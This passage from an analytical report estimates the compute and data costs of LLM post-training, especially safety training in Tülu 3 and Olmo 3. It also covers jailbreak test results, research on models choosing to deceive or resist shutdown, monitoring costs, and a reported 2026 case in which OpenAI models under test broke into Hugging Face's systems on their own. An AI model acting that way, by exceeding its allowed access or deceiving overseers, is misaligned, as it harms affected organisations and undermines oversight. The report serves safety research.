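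These totals can't be divided between pretraining and post-training, because the study's final runs include both stages and much of the remaining compute serves both. A developer may train a small base model to find out whether a new data mixture makes later reinforcement learning more effective, or generate synthetic problems for both mid-training and SFT. Suppose a company uses 9.6 percent of its research compute on final runs, in which post-training takes 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. For the whole programme, that share would be 0.9 percent if all the other research compute counted as pretraining, and over 1,000 percent if it all counted as post-training.

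Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it separates training from research.

### Human-data budgets

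The available figures on human data are mostly for the companies that sell it. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a large labeling company, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. They added up the major labeling companies' 2024 revenue and found that the total was 3.1 times the compute cost of training six leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

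That ratio overstates the role of human data because it compares the labeling companies' revenue from all customers and projects with the compute cost of only six final runs. If those runs accounted for a tenth of their developers' research compute, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, labeling would cost about 30 percent as much as research compute. Even if OpenAI had been Scale AI's only customer in 2024, its payments to the company would have equaled about 17 percent of its spending on research compute.

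Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labeling growth to Mercor, a young company whose annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. A company that small could hardly have raised an industry total that much, so the 88-fold figure is probably an average of the companies' growth rates.

Developers pay for only a small part of the human work they use. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates what it would cost to have people write the training data of 64 models from scratch, and argues that paying the writers should be the largest expense in developing a model. Most of that text is pretraining data, and developers seldom pay the people who wrote it.

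### Whether money or compute is the tighter limit

The answer depends on how much compute each training item uses. The table gives the final run's cost per prompt, pair or problem, calculated at $2 per GPU-hour except where Zhu and Kang give a dollar figure.

| Training | Compute cost | Items | Compute per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | $160 | 271,409 | $0.0006 |
| Tülu 3 8B, RLVR | $1,040 | 29,946 | $0.03 |
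| InstructGPT, SFT and RLHF | $8,300 | 45,932 | $0.18 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $3.57 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | $200,000 | about 52,000 | $3.85 |

For SFT and preference optimization, the cost of data is a tighter limit than the cost of compute. Even a judgement from GPT-4o cost over 50 times as much as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting preference pair, and a human expert costs thousands of times more than GPT-4o. A small team that doubled its processors would gain little unless it could also pay for new data.

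In long reinforcement learning runs, compute costs more than data if a program or a model can produce the problems for a few cents each. The developer can then reuse the problems many times, and the number of rollouts it can afford becomes the limit. If experts wrote the problems at $100 each, data would still cost more than compute in every row of the table.

Processors are scarce at the largest companies, even for teams with money. Anthropic states in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute, and links its revenue to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A research team at such a company competes with paying customers for chips, and a larger data budget doesn't get it more of them.

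This could change as developers run out of problems that are easy to generate and check. Zhu and Kang expect high-quality human data to become the bottleneck. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue forecasts that developers will invest as much in data as in compute, and that spending on data will pass $100 billion a year by 2030. Scale AI's expected revenue for 2025 was 2 percent of that amount.

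## How much compute goes to safety training

Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on its safety examples took about 23 H100-hours, or less than 0.002 percent of the GPU time listed on Llama 3.1 8B's model card. At $2 an hour, that is about $45. This estimate covers only one kind of safety work, and other definitions give much larger figures.

### Three meanings of safety cost

The broadest definition of safety training counts all SFT and preference optimization, because a base model continues text and needs these stages before it will reliably refuse anything. The two stages took 272 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, but most of that compute went to teaching the model other things, such as mathematics and coding. Mathematics problems from a single source make up a third of the examples in the SFT data for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

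A narrower definition includes only examples about refusals, misuse and staying within instructions. This is closest to what people usually mean by safety training, and the compute it covers can be estimated when developers publish their data.

Safety research, testing and monitoring also use compute, but most of it never changes the released model's weights, so it isn't counted in the post-training share.

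| | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All SFT and DPO, GPU-hours | 272 | 10,400 |
| Share of pretraining | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Safety examples only, GPU-hours | 23 to 42 | about 420 |
| Share of pretraining | 0.002% to 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Safety research, testing and monitoring | not published | not published |

### Tülu 3's safety data

The safety part of Tülu 3's SFT data comes from three sets of prompts. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each. They contain direct requests for harmful help, disguised ones (jailbreaks), and harmless requests that the model should answer. CoCoNot supplies another 10,983, covering requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with, including some that are incomplete, can't be answered, or treat the model as a person.

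The safety data makes up 110,983 of the 939,344 SFT prompts, or 11.8 percent. If these examples are as long as the average, they account for 22.7 of the 192 GPU-hours that SFT took. Refusals are often short, so the true figure may be lower.

Some safety prompts also went into DPO. Lambert and colleagues list 63,695 across their preference data but don't specify how many the 8-billion-parameter model used. If it used all of them, they made up 23 percent of its pairs and took 19 of the 80 GPU-hours, which brings the upper estimate for both stages to 42 GPU-hours. That is less than 0.01 percent of Llama's pretraining compute, even using the lower estimate of about 500,000 GPU-hours.

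### What 23 GPU-hours achieved

To measure the effect of the safety data, Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT without it. The model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. No other score changed by more than 2 points, and a few rose slightly.

| Benchmark | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety average | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 |
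| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Across the eleven benchmarks other than safety, the model trained with safety data scored 0.6 points higher on average. Different random seeds moved the overall average by up to 0.3 points, so this advantage may be chance, but there is no sign of an alignment tax. The safety gain alone raised the twelve-benchmark average by 1.5 points, at about 15 GPU-hours per point, compared with about 20 for DPO.

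A score of 74.7 is high for a model trained without dedicated safety data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.2 on the same tests, while two other models built from Llama 3 8B with SFT on different data scored only 43.5 and 47.8. Much of Tülu 3's remaining SFT data contains answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so the model probably learned some of the same behavior.

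The tests may also overstate Tülu 3's safety. Two of the six come from the same projects as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The team removed training prompts that overlapped with the test questions, but the model has still trained on attacks in a similar style. Lambert and colleagues kept some benchmarks aside until development had ended for most skills, but none for safety, so the 18-point gain may not carry over fully to new kinds of attack.

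The result fits earlier work on small safety datasets. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data made LLaMA models much safer without reducing their general performance. Too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tülu 3's developers guarded against this by including pairs of similar prompts, one to refuse and one to answer.

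### Safety scores fell in the later stages

Tülu 3's safety average dropped to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. The decline was very uneven across the six tests.

| Test, 8-billion-parameter model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest (direct and disguised requests) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests and harmless lookalikes) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
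| JailbreakTrigger (13 kinds of jailbreak) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| WildJailbreakTest (disguised requests) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now (harmful requests inside jailbreak templates) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The model still refused almost all plainly harmful requests, but it became much worse at refusing them when they were placed inside a jailbreak template. The Do-Anything-Now test accounts for more than half of the fall in the average. The score on XSTest rose, possibly because the model refused fewer harmless questions.

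The preference data may explain part of the decline. GPT-4o didn't rate the answers for harmlessness, so a refusal could score lower than an answer that did what the user asked.

RLVR used no safety prompts and rewarded only correct mathematics and compliance with instructions. It took 520 GPU-hours, more than 20 times the estimate for safety SFT, and the average safety score fell by another 1.7 points. The 70-billion-parameter model's score also fell, from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR. The 405-billion-parameter model lost 2.2 points in DPO and regained 1.2 in RLVR.

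Even so, the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 10 points above Meta's assistant. Reducing the losses would probably have taken little compute. Doubling the compute for safety SFT would have added less than 3 percent to post-training compute, and mixing a few thousand safety prompts into RLVR would have added little more. Lambert and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by its scores on MATH and IFEval, so a checkpoint with better safety scores had no particular advantage.

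### Safety data in newer models

Olmo 3 reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts. The number of safety examples has stayed at roughly 100,000, but total SFT data has more than doubled, so safety's share has fallen.

| Data | Safety examples | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 110,983 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, SFT | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT | 110,295 | 5.1% |
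| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | no safety category | – |

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without long reasoning. For Olmo 3 Think, applying the shares to one SFT run and one DPO run gives about 420 GPU-hours of safety training. That is about 1 percent of post-training for the first release and 0.3 percent for Olmo 3.1 Think, which had 21 more days of reinforcement learning. The estimate is probably too high, because mathematics examples tend to contain longer reasoning than safety examples.

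In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data. They count 150,000 safety examples among the 2.15 million conversations, or 7 percent, while Olmo 3's own list has 110,295. SFT covered about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion in pretraining and mid-training, so the safety examples took roughly 0.04 to 0.05 percent as much compute as training the base model.

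For DeepSeek-R1, only an upper limit is available. The reinforcement learning steps that used its safety reward model took about 0.14 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and safety was only part of that work.

Olmo 3's scores show that compute is a weak predictor of safety. After SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 64.8 on safety and the Instruct model 92.1, though both were trained on largely the same safety prompts. The difference may come from the source of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the Think model's safety answers and reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 63.6 on the same evaluation, so Olmo 3 Think may have acquired R1's weaknesses.

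Later training raised the Think model's safety score to 68.8 in the first release and 83.6 after the extended run, even though the reinforcement learning data had no safety category. One possible cause is that some of the general chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples, and a language model judged the answers. The extended run also made the model much better at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning without dedicated safety data therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, although it did with the smaller Tülu 3.

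Olmo 3's development also produced some evidence of an alignment tax. Ettinger and colleagues tested each kind of data separately by adding up to 100,000 examples of it to a base set of 100,000. In the Instruct experiments, adding safety data lowered the average on other benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, the lowest of any addition, and the coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. In the Think experiments, safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9. Safety examples may have made up nearly half of the data in these tests, far more than in a finished recipe, so a developer who increased the safety share tenfold couldn't assume that other skills would be unaffected.

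### Reasoning about rules

In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to recall its safety rules and work out how they apply before it answers. The method has four steps:

1. Give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Use a second model, which also has the rules, to judge the results and keep the good ones.
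3. Remove the rules from the prompts and train on what remains with SFT, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a judge that can read the rules scores new answers.

The model, rather than people, writes the example answers, and it also generates rollouts during training. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute this takes. The next table compares the training compute for a single safety prompt under assumed lengths. It uses 6N FLOPs per token for SFT and 12N for reinforcement learning with GRPO and a judge as large as the model.

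| Training on one safety prompt | Answers | Tokens each | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a short refusal | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| SFT on an answer with reasoning | 1 | 2,000 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 16 | 2,000 | 210 |
| Reinforcement learning on a long agent task | 16 | 50,000 | 5,300 |

The last row matters because models now work as agents, using tools and taking many steps on their own. An agent given a harmless request can break a rule an hour later, for example by using a password it found along the way. A training set of prompts and refusals doesn't cover this. To train for it, the model has to carry out the whole task repeatedly in a simulated environment, and the judge has to read everything the model did.

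For a dense model with 32 billion parameters, pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, training once on short refusals to 100,000 safety prompts would take about 0.0005 percent as much compute as pretraining. With the same number of prompts, reinforcement learning with reasoning would take 0.12 percent, and long agent tasks about 3 percent. The last two shares would be higher in GPU-hours because generation is slow. These figures exclude the work of building realistic environments, which may be the harder part because each one needs tools, files and some way to detect a violation.

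As a share of pretraining compute, safety training for agents could exceed InstructGPT's entire post-training. It would still be a minority of the compute in a reinforcement learning programme the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, which used over 10 percent of pretraining compute. A developer can also save compute by adding safety checks to coding tasks the model will practise anyway, so that the extra compute goes mainly to running the judge. This works only if the tasks give the model real opportunities to break a rule.

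### Safety data in pretraining

Some researchers want to start earlier. Later fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and a model that has learned harmful material in pretraining is hard to make forget it. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built safety into the pretraining data of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They made several changes:

- Classifiers scored web text for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 5.
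- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote harmful passages with explanations and context, producing about 100 billion tokens. A page about a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- The most harmful texts became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then educational articles on the same subjects.
- A special tag marked potentially unsafe passages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

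The share of successful attacks fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent with no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. Part of the improvement depends on the search procedure, which adds compute every time someone uses the model.

Preparing the data can take more compute than training on them. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as one of their classifiers. If it processed all 600 billion tokens of web text, that took 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than the 6.1 × 10^21 needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text. The same scoring would equal only 7 percent of the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The team released both data and a classifier, so others needn't repeat all of the work.

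Tice and colleagues addressed a different risk, that an AI system might deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. They suspected that models learn such behaviour partly from text about dangerous AI, including science fiction and safety research. To test this, they pretrained several versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model on different amounts of such text, using about 20,000 H100-hours per run. Each model then answered questions that described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

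| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices | On topics without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text, so training on them took about 200 GPU-hours. Generating them probably took more compute. If a 32-billion-parameter model generated all 5.5 billion tokens about aligned AI at 5 percent utilization, this would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. General performance fell by at most 4 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks.

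These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had generated thousands of documents for each question in the first column. The second column is better evidence because they generated no documents for those questions. But choosing the right option in a described situation is much easier than behaving well through a long task, which the experiment doesn't test.

This approach moves safety compute from post-training to pretraining. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 2 on post-training, one of them for safety. If the safety unit moves into pretraining, the post-training share falls from 2 percent to about 1 percent, even though the developer uses as much compute for safety as before. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the 5.5 billion tokens about aligned AI outnumbered the 4 billion in the whole SFT stage. They were also at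 least 20 times the safety part of that stage, so a count of safety compute in post-training alone would have missed nearly all of it.

### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute publishes enough data to estimate safety's share of training, but even the institute doesn't report safety compute separately. Closed-model developers usually disclose neither the number of safety examples nor the compute used on them.

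The best-known compute commitment was for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

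OpenAI's promise of 20 percent covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. If its compute later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2 percent of the total. That would still have been far more than any published estimate of the compute used for safety post-training. OpenAI gave no public account of how much the team used, so outsiders can't check the report that it broke the promise.

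In 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the compute used for generation. At that rate, monitoring would take a lot of compute even for an open model. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, 20 of the 28 machines generated rollouts. Monitoring the 21-day extension at OpenAI's rate would have taken about 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly 40 times the estimate for Olmo 3's safety training.

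Testing also takes a noticeable amount of compute. Ettinger and colleagues used between 10 and 20 percent of their compute for evaluation while developing the recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model. Safety was only one of many things they tested. A developer that also runs red-teaming and long agent tests could easily use more compute on safety testing than on safety training.

### Two readings of a low share

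One reading is that safety training is cheap enough for nearly any developer. Tülu 3 supports this, since about $45 of GPU time raised its safety average by 18 points. The data needn't cost much either. If GPT-4o wrote all 111,000 answers at 300 tokens each, they would cost about $330 at OpenAI's 2024 prices. The prompts are public and were reused to train both Olmo 3 and the models of Tice and colleagues. A developer therefore can't cite the price of compute as the reason for releasing a model that readily answers direct requests for harmful help.

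These figures cover only the compute needed to apply a known method to known attacks. They leave out the work of collecting jailbreaks and the compute that trained the models whose answers Tülu 3 learned from. Safety training with so little compute gave good protection against plain requests but much weaker protection against someone determined to get around it. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 failed to refuse 38 percent of the requests in the Do-Anything-Now test, even though the test's templates were already public.

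The share may instead be low because developers attempt so little safety training. Neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 had a safety category in its data for reinforcement learning, the stage that has grown most. Their SFT safety examples mainly cover misuse by users, while much of the concern about newer models is that they will do harm on their own initiative. After SFT and DPO with Olmo 3's safety data, the version of Tice and colleagues' 2026 model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues attribute some of their post-training results to this mismatch between the safety data and the risks they tested.

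The most serious failure of 2026 was of this second kind. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were under test, and no user had asked them to attack the company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it spent on safety training, so the incident doesn't prove that it spent too little. GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate for forbidden cyberattack requests shows that OpenAI can train models to refuse users. Keeping a model within its limits during a long task is a different problem, which refusal tests barely measure.

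The evidence favours the second reading for everything beyond ordinary refusals, but it doesn't show that developers should put more compute into the same data. Olmo 3 Think used far more compute on safety examples than the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and scored much lower after SFT. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, training on text about the behaviour they wanted to change helped. With the same post-training and instruction, the model also trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the model without those stories.

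That took about 1 percent of the base model's training compute, hundreds of times the share that Tülu 3's safety data took. A small laboratory may still be able to afford it. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added the documents only during mid-training, the last tenth of the base model's training. For a model of that size, mid-training takes about 2,000 H100-hours, or $4,000, and a developer can run it on an existing base model.
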